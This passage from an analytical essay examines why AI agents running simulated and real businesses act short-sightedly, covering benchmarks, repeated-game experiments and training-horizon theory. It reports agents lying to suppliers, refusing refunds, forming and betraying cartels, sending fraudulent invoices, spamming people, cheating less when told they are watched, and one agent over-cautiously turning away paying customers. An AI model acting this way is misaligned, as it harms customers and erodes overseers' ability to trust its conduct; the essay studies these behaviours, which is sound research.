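Two other runs failed because of false beliefs about time or about the shop's prospects. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the last day and stopped filling empty places, with 83 days to go. That choice would have been sensible if the shop had been about to close. Qwen noticed the error only after day 285. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and took no action in about two-thirds of the remaining sessions.

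### Cheap suppliers and idle cash

Buying cheap supplies can also save money now but reduce sales later. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, with five suppliers for every product. Poor quality there leads to returns and bad reviews, which reduce later demand. The agents chose the cheapest supplier 55.6 percent of the time and the best one 21.5 percent. Random choice would have picked the best supplier 20 percent of the time, so the agents gave quality almost no weight.

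Agents may choose the cheapest supplier more out of ignorance about quality than out of impatience. They can see each supplier's price but have to infer quality from return rates and reviews, which they often did not check. The cheapest supplier can also be the right choice if the better one charges too much. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis identifies recurring problems but does not isolate their causes. In the two runs that lasted all 180 days, the agents later attended to more than 99 percent of stockouts, returns and expired goods, which would be unlikely if they generally neglected delayed effects.

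Lower quality is sometimes the better long-run choice, so it isn't reliable evidence that an agent is short-sighted. In *EcoGym*, by Hu, Xia and colleagues (2026), agents ran a content platform for a simulated year and tried to maximize its average number of daily users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 643 items of middling quality and averaged 1,595 daily users. The runner-up, Gemini 3 Pro, produced about half as many items, but of higher quality, and averaged 1,396.

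Some agents fail to invest at all. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as cross-border traders and found that weaker ones left money idle, even though the business had fixed daily costs. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 15 models that each managed a simulated football club for 20 years. Models that held more of their club's worth in cash tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.50 (−1 would mean an exactly reversed order). Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, which counts cash above a certain level at only 30 percent of its value.

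Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the football managers that hoarded cash. In year 10 it wrote that idle money should go into better players, and in year 19 that it should turn its reserves into young ones. It finished with about 2,100 million credits unspent. It had identified the better long-term strategy but failed to carry it out. The model also became less active as its runs in CEO-Bench and MerchantBench went on.

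FM-Bench also measures horizon more directly. New facilities and youth academies take years to pay off, so a manager should invest in them early and stop toward the end. Wang and colleagues compared how often each model made such investments in years 2 to 16 and in years 17 to 20. Models that cut back more tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.58. Fable 5 went from 2.4 such investments a season to 0.8, while Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19.

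The correlation is only about −0.3 within each of the three random seeds, and good managers may cut back at the right time without succeeding because of it. Still, Gemini 3.5 Flash mistakenly invested as if the club had many more years ahead, which is the opposite of acting for the short term.

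## Fixed end dates and missing penalties

A task can reward quick gains by ending before the resulting damage occurs, or by having no penalty for bad conduct. We should check for both before looking for a fault in the agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong to keep building in year 19 of its football simulation only because the simulation stopped after year 20. An end date can likewise make refusing a refund the right choice.

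### How reputation keeps sellers honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave the standard account of why sellers who could cheat often don't. They considered a seller whose customers can't judge quality before paying. The seller can save money once by delivering something worse, but customers who find out stop buying. The seller stays honest if the future income it would lose, discounted to the present, is larger than the one-time gain.

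This works only if the seller charges more than its costs, since a seller that makes no profit on its sales loses nothing when customers leave. Price competition therefore weakens the incentive. If a price war cuts what an agent earns from a customer from $0.50 to $0.25 a week, a $3 refund takes 12 weeks to earn back instead of six. Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest machine, so agents there may have little future income to protect.

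A known last day is a bigger problem. If everyone knows that trading stops on day 365, the seller has no later income to lose on that day, so it cheats, and customers who foresee this stay away. Nothing the seller does on day 364 can then affect its income on day 365, so it cheats on day 364 too. The same reasoning applies to day 363, and so on back to the first day.

The argument holds only if customers look ahead, and nothing in the published rules suggests that the customers in these simulations do. Customers who react only to past treatment give the agent a reason to behave well until close to the end. In the refund example, refusing becomes the better choice only in the last five weeks, about a tenth of the year, so the end date alone can't explain why Claude Opus 5 paid almost no refunds at any point.

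Rivals in the Arena are also agents that know the year ends. Strict backward reasoning implies that they should never form a cartel, yet Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games. David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered a possible reason in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). They studied a chain store facing a series of possible competitors, who think there is a small chance that the store will always fight. An ordinary store then gains by fighting early competitors, because giving in would reveal that it doesn't always fight. It stops only when few competitors remain.

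A selfish cartel member can likewise gain by keeping its word for most of the year, as long as the others think it might be an agent that always does. Agents in the Arena have good reason to be unsure, because they don't know which model is behind each rival's human name.

An uncertain end date also gives an agent a reason to protect its reputation, because there is no known last day to reason back from. If a business has a chance p of closing each week, an agent that values later money in full should still discount income by a factor of 1 − p for each week until it arrives. In the refund example, the agent should pay as long as the weekly chance of closing is below one in seven.

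### Putting a value on what is left

Vending-Bench 2 counts only cash, so a business with many loyal customers gets the same score as one with none if their final balances are equal. An owner would value the first business more, because it could keep trading or be sold. Similarly, in CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had lost all its customers by day 420, but this lowered its score only by what they would have paid before day 500.

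Economists call the value of what remains at the end the terminal value. If the score includes it, the agent should take the quick gain only if it exceeds the income lost before the end plus the fall in terminal value.

Suppose the operator credits the agent at the end with m weeks' profit for each customer it still has. With n weeks left, and ignoring discounting, refusing the $3 refund costs an expected

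q × $0.50 × (n + m)

where q is the chance that a refusal drives the customer away. The agent should pay when this is more than $3.

| Credit for each remaining customer | If every refusal loses the customer | If one refusal in ten loses the customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pay if more than 6 weeks remain | Never pay during the year |
| 6 weeks' profit ($3) | Always pay | Never pay during the year |
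| 52 weeks' profit ($26) | Always pay | Pay if more than 8 weeks remain |
| 104 weeks' profit ($52) | Always pay | Always pay |

When refusals are sure to lose customers, a credit of $3 is enough to remove the incentive to cheat at the end. When refusals seldom lose customers, the credit has to be much larger. If they never do, a credit of any size makes no difference, because the agent arrives at the last day with the same customers either way.

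The operator also needs a credible way to calculate the credit. If the operator bases it on the last month's profit, the agent can raise its score by delaying costs until after the end date. Departing chief executives and owners preparing to sell a company can face a similar temptation.

### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

A very short scoring window can make investment look worse than doing nothing. In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, lists a loss for all 15. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

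| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three.

All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so the agents had to pay for customers before earning anything from them. Of Fable 5.2's five businesses, the one with no sales lost the least ($95), while the one that sold $338 worth of funeral programs lost the most ($503).

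Its business selling energy-code reports to builders made four sales totaling $316 and lost $134. Two more sales at the same average price would have covered the loss with no further spending. A builder may need a report for each new house, so some of the advertising could have led to repeat orders later, but orders after hour 77 would not have counted. Repeat orders are less likely for funeral programs, because a family rarely needs a second one soon.

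It is unclear whether any of these businesses would have become profitable. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with roughly 4 percent for a typical business run by people, according to Faisal. The results cover only five businesses per model over three days in the holiday season, so they don't show how these models would invest or treat customers over a year.

The short window wasn't the only reason for Astra's restraint. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", but the company put this conclusion down to pessimism more than data, according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Faisal reports that Astra wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses and that it asked for human help 21 times. It also turned down customers who were ready to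 pay, because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. An agent this cautious might have done little even with a full year.

Agents on a short deadline don't always show restraint. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour test in which each agent got $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". Most of the agents slept most of the time, but Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. An agent that runs for only three days has little reputation to lose, so it may be more likely to commit fraud. The agents took in no revenue, but Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so the test can't show whether anyone would have paid them.

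### Games with different chances of ending

Repeated games allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the expected length of play while keeping everything else the same. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

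Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, then always defects. If the chance of another round is always δ, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average, and defecting throughout earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is better when δ is above 1/2.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested chances on both sides of this line. Each tournament began with 24 players, two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. Every player met every other one, and successful players gained copies after each of the five phases. The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the chance of stopping and the history of the match, and told them to maximize their total score. The more advanced models cooperated at these rates:

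| Chance of stopping after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini mostly cooperated when the future was long enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and almost never otherwise. Defecting was the correct response to the third tournament, though it could look like impatience to someone who saw only that tournament. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase. Retaliation may partly explain Gemini's 2 percent cooperation rate, because defectors soon made up most of the players. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with models that are now old.

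Even so, some of Gemini's individual decisions were short-sighted. In a match with a 25 percent chance of stopping, it wrote, "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term," and defected. Its opponent was following a forgiving strategy, which would have returned to cooperation if Gemini had, and the 75 percent chance of another round was high enough to make cooperating the better choice. Gemini gave too much weight to the chance that the game would end.

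In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, and told each model to maximize its own points. On a scale from 0 percent (everyone defects) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates), average payoffs were 7 percent in one-off games and 59 percent when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round. So these models' choices depend on whether more rounds may follow.

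Reputation worked less well than repeated play with the same partner. In another version of the games, players met a new partner each round and could see how that partner had behaved before. Payoffs reached 32 percent, but only 23 percent when players could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. If agents in business respond the same way, they may put more effort into keeping a regular customer than into earning good reviews.

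Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 70 and 90 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, and found that it made no difference when the same partners kept playing each other. With the payoffs used in *CoopEval*, a perfectly rational player could cooperate whenever that chance is above 50 percent, so this result doesn't show that the models ignore the horizon. The result for reputation is harder to reconcile with rational play, because the models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely.

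Stating the horizon may not be enough if the agent doesn't attend to it. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, against opponents that followed fixed generous or exploitative strategies. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds in each of four settings. Models trained to reason at length before answering tended to put too much weight on immediate points. A brief reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of them more willing to return cooperation.

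The reminder didn't change the payoffs or the number of rounds, so the task alone can't explain the earlier choices. It may have corrected a misreading of the goal, or drawn attention to information about the future that the models already had but weren't using. Much larger models may not need the reminder.

### Penalties, instructions and simulated customers

An agent can also ignore its reputation because there is no penalty for losing it. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes an episode from the July Arena games. The agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to management and asked for a fine or disqualification, but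 management never intervened.

The only penalty came from the rival, and it may have been very small. Suppose three agents had been sharing sales equally, all their customers went to Sol for one day, and everyone then settled at $2.14. Sol would have sold three times as much that day, at a profit of 64 cents a bottle instead of 65. After that, it would have earned one cent less per bottle than before, and the lost profit would have taken about 127 days to cancel the gain. A lasting price war would have made the betrayal much more expensive, so whether it was short-sighted depends on what Sol could expect its rivals to do next.

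Instructions can weaken restraint further. One Vending-Bench prompt told the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance after a year. The agent may take this to mean that more methods are allowed, but the phrase doesn't shorten the deadline. Models respond to it differently. Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds in Vending-Bench, while GPT-5.5 quoted true prices.

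According to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, one version of the Arena prompt included a threat to shut down agents that earned less than their competitors. This gave the agents something to gain after the last day, but only through their profit ranking. Loyal customers still had no value at the end, and harming a rival became as useful as earning more.

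Agents may also treat customers differently when they believe the customers aren't real. Claude Fable 5 used this belief as an excuse to withhold a payment. Andon Labs found that the model would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the company tried to make it. The company speculated that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect more than conduct that does serious harm. If that is right, agents will respond to penalties mostly when they expect someone to enforce them.

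Claude Fable 5.2 knew even more about its situation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a Vending-Bench 2 run in which the model recognized the test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales. Customer treatment isn't one of those factors, so an agent that remembers the formula has good reason to think that refusing refunds costs it nothing.

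Fable 5.2 didn't become bolder, though. It treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. It ranked twelfth. Small orders look impatient because they save cash now and raise costs later, but they also limit the loss if a supplier disappears with the money.

Models can also behave better when they believe someone is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The horizon was the same with and without the line. A newer model's good conduct in a recognizable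 simulation may therefore reveal little about how much it values future customers.

### Behavior the task does not explain

The task itself explains well the behavior that brought no later penalty, such as false price quotes that a supplier can't check and perhaps refused refunds in Vending-Bench 2. The end date also explains why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wound down their software companies, though Sol may have started too early. In MerchantBench, the instructions explained how bad reviews reduce traffic, and agents sometimes gave up profit to protect their ratings, which fits this explanation.

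Fixed end dates and missing penalties don't explain the cases where the rules included a delayed penalty and the agent still had plenty of time. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped investing in its software company with about half of the 500 days left. Agents in RetailBench kept choosing the cheapest suppliers, although poor quality reduced later demand. As a football manager, Opus 4.8 wrote that it should invest its idle cash and then left it unspent, although no scoring rule encouraged this. Qwen3.7-Max stopped adding products to its shop in response to an end date, but it had the date wrong by 80 days.

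Bonnie's refund is harder to classify, because Opus 4.6 kept her money despite expecting some risk of bad reviews. It may have judged that the money outweighed the risk, or it may have given later losses too little weight. Andon Labs could find out by telling the agent exactly how many sales it would lose by refusing a refund and crediting it for the customers it has left at the end. If Opus 4.6 still refused when paying was clearly worth more, neither the deadline nor a missing penalty could be the reason.

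## Training on short episodes

If an agent neglects the future when its task gives it no reason to, it may have learned to do so in training. A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages, while most published training setups use tasks of a few dozen to a few hundred turns. If customers leave only after a training episode ends, nothing in that episode discourages the model from driving them away.

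### How training sets a horizon

Suppose a developer trains a model by having it run a small shop. The model answers emails, orders stock and refuses a refund. Then the episode ends, and training makes these actions more or less likely depending on how much money the shop has gained. After thousands of episodes, the model will tend to refuse refunds if refusing gained the shop more money before the episodes ended, even if it would have hurt the shop later.

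The training procedure may also discount later rewards. It then adds them up as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the next step and γ is the discount factor per step. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. This isn't a sharp limit, since a reward 100 steps away still has 37 percent of its full weight.

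If the agent takes ten steps a day, a consequence 30 days away is 300 steps away. At γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent of the weight of an immediate consequence. The table applies different discount factors to the $0.50 a week that the customer in the refund example brings in, assuming the business has no end date.

| Discount factor per step | Effective horizon | Weight of a consequence 30 days away | Value of the customer today |
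|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps (10 days) | 5% | $0.49 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps (100 days) | 74% | $6.89 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps (1,000 days) | 97% | $71.18 |

The $3 refund is worth paying only if the discount factor is above about 0.998, so it is worth paying at 0.999 but not at 0.99. An agent that acts many times a day can therefore be extremely impatient even when its discount factor looks close to 1.

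### Training without a discount

Many methods for training language models don't discount later rewards. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives a typical objective, in which the model maximizes the expected value of a single reward for the whole episode. The reward depends on whether the agent's final answer is correct. An action in the first turn counts as much as one in the last, but nothing that happens after the final answer counts.

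A cut-off like this can teach an agent the same choice as a steep discount. If a training episode ends three weeks after a refusal, the reward includes the $3 saved but only $1.50 of the lost purchases. Refusing raises the reward by $1.50, so training encourages it. Training would discourage refusing only if the episode lasted more than six weeks after the refusal. When the reward is a human rating of one reply, the episode may be no longer than that reply.

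Ending an episode does no harm if the task is finished and nothing would have followed, which is usually the case when an agent fixes a software bug or answers a question. But a model trained on such tasks gets little practice at giving up money today for more next month, and it is unclear what it carries over from them to running a business. It might learn a habit of getting results within a hundred turns or so, or it might learn to do as well as possible by whatever end date its instructions give. Only the habit would cause short-term behavior in a year-long test.

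Claude Fable 5 invested early in its software company and football club, which suggests that at least some models don't have a strong habit of this kind.

### When a time limit looks like an ending

Developers often stop episodes early for convenience, which is called truncation. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) mainly argues that a training procedure has to treat truncation differently from a real ending. When a developer stops the simulation of a healthy business, its future income is missing from the record, not zero as it would be after a bankruptcy.

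Many training procedures keep an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. They update it after every step by comparing it with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. At a real ending, the target is only the reward just received. Pardo and colleagues argue that the procedure should keep adding the estimate when a time limit stops the episode:

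target = r at a real ending
target = r + γ × v(s′) otherwise, including at a time limit

Here r is the reward just received, and v(s′) is the estimated value of the situation the agent has reached.

In the refund example, suppose the episode stops after three weeks, with 37 weeks of business left. If the agent paid the refund, the customer has brought in $1.50 and should bring in another $18.50. Paying is then worth $17 more than refusing if the correction is applied, and $1.50 less if it isn't.

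Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another. Agents lost 1 point per move, and each training episode lasted at most three steps. The standard agent always went for the nearest reward, even when it was too far away to reach in time. The agent with the correction learned to go for the larger reward from anywhere on the grid, even when it was more than three steps away. Its episodes began in random places, so it could learn the value of squares near the large reward and then use those values when it started farther away.

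They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, in episodes of only 200 steps. With the correction, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours. In another test, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent with the correction reached far more targets than the standard agent.

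When the time limit is part of the task, the agent should take it into account. Pardo and colleagues gave another hopping robot a clock and a 300-step limit. It learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. An agent that refuses refunds in the last weeks of the year does much the same thing.

The correction works only if the estimates of future reward are good. A training procedure can't learn that a customer is worth another $18.50 if its episodes never include a customer returning after three weeks. Starting some episodes late in the year, with old customers and unpaid debts already in place, would help. Group-based training methods, which many developers use for language models, usually don't estimate future reward, so they would need to get the estimate another way, such as from the credit for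 remaining customers described earlier. Companies try something similar when they pay managers in shares that vest years later.

### One reward for thousands of actions

Longer episodes bring later consequences into the reward, but they also make the reward harder to learn from, because it is harder to work out which actions caused it. This problem is called credit assignment, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it in language models. Common methods give the same credit to everything the model wrote during an episode. If an agent takes one bad action in turn 3, then dozens of good ones, and still fails, training discourages all of them equally.

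*SENTINEL* (2026) explains that group-based methods have the agent attempt each task several times and learn from the differences in reward. Suppose four attempts at the vending year end with $9,000, $10,000, $11,000 and $12,000. The average is $10,500, so training encourages everything the agent did in the two better runs, most strongly in the $12,000 run. If the agent refused Bonnie's refund in that run, training encourages the refusal, even if it lowered the final balance. If the agent refuses every refund in all four runs, the differences between them can't show whether paying would have been better.

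Luck evens out over many runs, but the number needed can be very large. Refusing the $3 refund with 40 weeks left costs the agent $17 on balance. If results vary as much as Claude Opus 5's, a tester would need about 240,000 runs where the agent pays and another 240,000 where it refuses to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect. Training is more efficient because an agent handles many refunds in each run, and training changes how it handles refunds in general.

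A developer could get a much clearer answer by training with the replay test described earlier, which compares both actions from the same moment. Zhang shows that the comparison is unbiased if the developer restores the full state of the simulation and keeps everything after the action the same. Restoring only the text the agent has read isn't enough, because the simulation may contain facts that aren't in the text.

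Records of past runs can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose an agent happens to pay refunds to customers of one hidden type and refuse them to the other type, and always ends up with the same balance. The records would look the same whether refunds help or hurt on average, so more records of the same kind would not show which is true.

### Rewards along the way

When the final reward is noisy, designers may add smaller rewards for apparent progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting the reward over and over.

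Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the condition under which added rewards are safe. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so an agent that goes around in a circle gains nothing. Added rewards of this form never change which policy is best, as long as the potential is zero at the end of the task when there is no discounting. With any other form, the designer can't be sure the best policy will stay the same without knowing more about the task.

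In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per move and gets 100 points at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move forward, the cyclist gains 2 points by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back. Each round trip then earns 1 point, so with enough round trips the cyclist can earn more than the 100 points at the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move back, each round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

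A badly designed bonus can also shorten an agent's horizon. Suppose a designer wants earlier feedback on a year-long business and adds a bonus equal to the bank balance on day 30. On day 25, the agent could spend $300 on advertising that will bring in $500 on day 60. Without the bonus, the advertising would raise the agent's total reward by $200. With the bonus, the agent also loses $300 of bonus, so the advertising lowers its total reward by $100 and training discourages it.

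The designer can fix this by subtracting the same bonus at the end of the year. The agent still gets early feedback, but the advertising is again worth $200. In the formula, the potential is zero until day 30, equals the day-30 balance from then on, and returns to zero at the end. But if the designer stops the episode on day 40, the agent keeps the bonus and the distortion returns.

A potential left over at a cut-off can also be useful if it is a good estimate of what the business will still earn, because it then has the same effect as the correction for time limits.

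### How long training episodes are

In his talk, Petersson said a year in Vending-Bench 2 takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 10 to 175 for the other benchmarks on his chart. He warned that Claude had generated the chart and that he had not surveyed every benchmark. The 2,000-turn figure is compatible with 3,000 to 6,000 messages, since a turn can include both the agent's command and the reply.

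The table shows how much of a 2,000-turn business year some published training setups would cover. *ToolAnchor* (2026) describes training for agents that use search and other tools. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to reproduce the results of research papers.

| Setup | Turns | Part of the vending year |
|---|---|---|
| Software-repair setup cited by Zhang | About 64 on average | 12 days |
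| *ToolAnchor* | At most 100 | 18 days |
| Earlier work, according to Liu and colleagues | 20 to 200 | 4 to 37 days |
| *KLong*, full attempts after imitation training | About 733 on average | 134 days |

An 18-day episode would include at most two of the weekly purchases lost by refusing the customer's $3 refund, so refusing would raise the reward. A 134-day episode could include 19, worth $9.50, so paying the refund would be better.

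These figures come from published research, and the leading AI companies may train on much longer episodes. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives no episode lengths.

Liu and colleagues found that training on long attempts can help a model with long tasks. They first trained their model to imitate complete attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, split into overlapping pieces to fit the context window. Its average number of turns rose from 115 to 733, and its score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research, rose from 38.6 to 55.9.

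Liu and colleagues then trained the agent with reinforcement learning. A full task took about 12 hours, so they stopped attempts after two hours in the first stage, four in the next and six in the last. After each stage, a judge model scored the code the agent had produced.

| Training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning up to 2 hours | 57.29 |
| Up to 4 hours | 58.65 |
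| Up to 6 hours | 62.59 |

Each stage built on the one before, so the six-hour model had more training as well as longer episodes, and the results don't distinguish the effects of the two. Imitation also brought a much larger gain than reinforcement learning. Developers may therefore be able to teach some long-horizon skills by showing a model complete examples, without waiting for it to finish long attempts of its own.

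*h1* (2025) reports a similar benefit from gradually lengthening chains of school math problems. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7 to 15.6 percent. Before training, the model solved 83 percent of single problems. If linking problems added no difficulty, it should have solved about 47 percent of chains of four, so long chains seem to require skills that single problems don't teach.

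### When a shorter horizon works better

Planning far ahead can make results worse if the agent doesn't understand its situation well. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate from limited data how their actions change the world, then choose the plan that looks best. They judged every plan with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a long horizon, but let the agents plan with a lower one.

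They proved an upper limit on the loss from planning this way. It has two parts. One part grows as the planning discount factor falls below the true one, because the agent ignores more of the future. The other part comes from errors in the agent's picture of the world, and is proportional to at least

1/(1 − γ)² × 1/√n

where n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this part at least a hundred times larger. Getting back to the same limit would take at least 10,000 times as much data. The limit describes the worst case, so actual losses can be much smaller.

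Planning far ahead can lead an agent to overfit, which means mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. An agent that looks only at the next reward picks the same policy whatever it believes about the later effects of its actions. A far-sighted agent has many more policies to choose from, and with little data, one of them is likely to look good by luck. In a world with ten situations and two possible actions in each, the number of policies that could look best rises from one to at least 256 as the horizon grows.

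Jiang and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size. The best planning factor was often well below 0.99 when the agents had little data, and it rose as they got more.

New businesses often have little data. An agent that has never seen a customer leave can only guess what a refusal will cost in month eight, and its guess may be worse than a simple rule based on the next few weeks. If the rule earns more over the year on average, following it isn't short-horizon behavior as defined here. But poor information doesn't justify short-horizon behavior when the instructions state the later penalty, as they did in MerchantBench, or when the agent could easily look up what it needs, as in RetailBench. Some researchers also favor short horizons in training for safety reasons.

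### The missing experiment

Dang, Just and Jia (2026) come closest to a controlled test of training horizon in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model doing computer tasks through typed commands. All versions had the same starting model and examples, but each learned only from the first part of each example, up to a token limit that differed between versions. Each version then made eight attempts at every test task.

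| Tokens kept from each example | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

The version trained on the shortest examples tended to stop too early. Longer examples taught the model to detect and recover from errors, but the longest ones also made it continue for longer than it needed to. Successful attempts took an average of 12.7 rounds in the version trained on the longest examples, compared with 10.8 in the 12,288-token version.

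Dang and colleagues improved the 16,384-token version by training first on short examples and then only on the later parts to which the model already assigned the highest probability. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. This suggests that long examples are more useful when developers choose them carefully.

The model gained nothing by quitting, so it may have stopped early because it had seen too few examples of what to do later in a task, not because it preferred early rewards. That could also explain why Claude Opus 4.8 and other agents became less active as their simulated businesses went on. But the study trained the model by imitation instead of with rewards, and keeping more of each example also meant training on more text. It measured success at computer tasks, so it can't show how an agent would treat a customer it might need next month.

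Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. It removed the training for Opus 4.8, and attributes both that model's better conduct and its weaker results in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business, to the removal. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992, less than a third of Opus 4.7's balance. This is evidence that training can affect how a model runs a simulated business. But Anthropic reported no change in the length of the training episodes, and the two models may differ in other ways.

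Petersson has also suggested that training may explain how Opus 4.8 spent money when it ran a real radio station. The model spent the station's income almost as soon as it arrived, partly on new songs, and he saw little sign of long-term investment. But as a football manager, the same model hoarded its cash. A general preference for spending early can't explain both, so the model may just be bad at deciding when to spend.

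No experiment has varied only the training horizon of a leading model and then measured its behavior over a simulated year. A developer could train one copy of the model on 100-turn pieces of a business simulation and another on full 2,000-turn years. The first copy would get 20 times as many episodes, so that both would train for the same number of turns. Its episodes would have to start at points throughout the year to cover the later months. A third copy would train on the short pieces with the correction for time limits.

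The test would then have all three copies decide whether to pay the $3 refund, with a known later loss and different numbers of weeks left. If only the copy trained on uncorrected short episodes refused when paying was clearly better, truncation would be the likely cause. If all three refused, something other than truncation would have to be the cause.

Cost may be one reason nobody has published such a test. *ToolAnchor* used 512 attempts for each update to the model. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees, so an update based on 512 full years would cost about $53,000, and training takes many updates. A developer running its own model would pay less than the list price, and could start with a smaller model and a business year of a few hundred turns.

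## Rewards that measure early results

A developer could train an agent on full simulated years and still teach it to act for the short term. Developers often reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result they want. If the proxy is measured early and the result comes late, training favors actions that raise the proxy, even when they make the result worse.

Suppose an agent runs a shop, and a customer asks whether a printer works with her phone. It doesn't. If the agent says it does, she buys the printer, sends it back a week later and never shops there again. If the agent tells the truth, she buys nothing that day but returns for other things. She rates the agent as soon as the conversation ends.

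| Agent's answer | Rating | Profit that day | Later profit | Profit for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
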